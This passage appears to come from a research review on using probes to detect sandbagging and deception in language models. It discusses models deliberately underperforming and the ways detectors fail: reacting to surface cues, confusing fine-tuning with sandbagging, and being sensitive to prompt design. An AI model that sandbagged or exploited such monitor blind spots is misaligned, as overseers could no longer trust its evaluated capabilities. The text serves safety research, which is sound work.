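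They had reasons to doubt the probe results. The probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives and repeated answer options, which are surface cues rather than signs of deception. Maple's scores looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger, more varied set. On Oak, the probes didn't indicate more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it had its password.

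A probe may also learn how a particular model came to sandbag. Le and colleagues used the value along their grafting direction as a detector. When fitted on school science, it detected sandbagging on WMDP with an AUROC near 1. But when they transferred it between models instructed to sandbag and models fine-tuned to do so, its AUROC averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0 to 1 across runs.

Researchers usually test a detector by how well it separates one sandbagging model from an honest one, according to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026). If only the sandbagging model was fine-tuned, a probe could pass this test by detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Testing the probe on a harmlessly fine-tuned model would control for this.

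The prompts used to train a probe can affect its performance as much as the model does. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected when a model was working under deceptive instructions, but not whether it had deceived anyone. Such a probe could flag a model that was told to sandbag but answered correctly anyway.

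*Telling FIBS* (2026) argues more optimistically that probes can detect sabotage effectively. Besides linear probes, it tests larger ones that read several layers and many tokens at once. These can combine weak signals that a linear probe on one layer would miss. But they can also learn more of the quirks of a particular training run, so testing them on harmlessly fine-tuned models is especially important.
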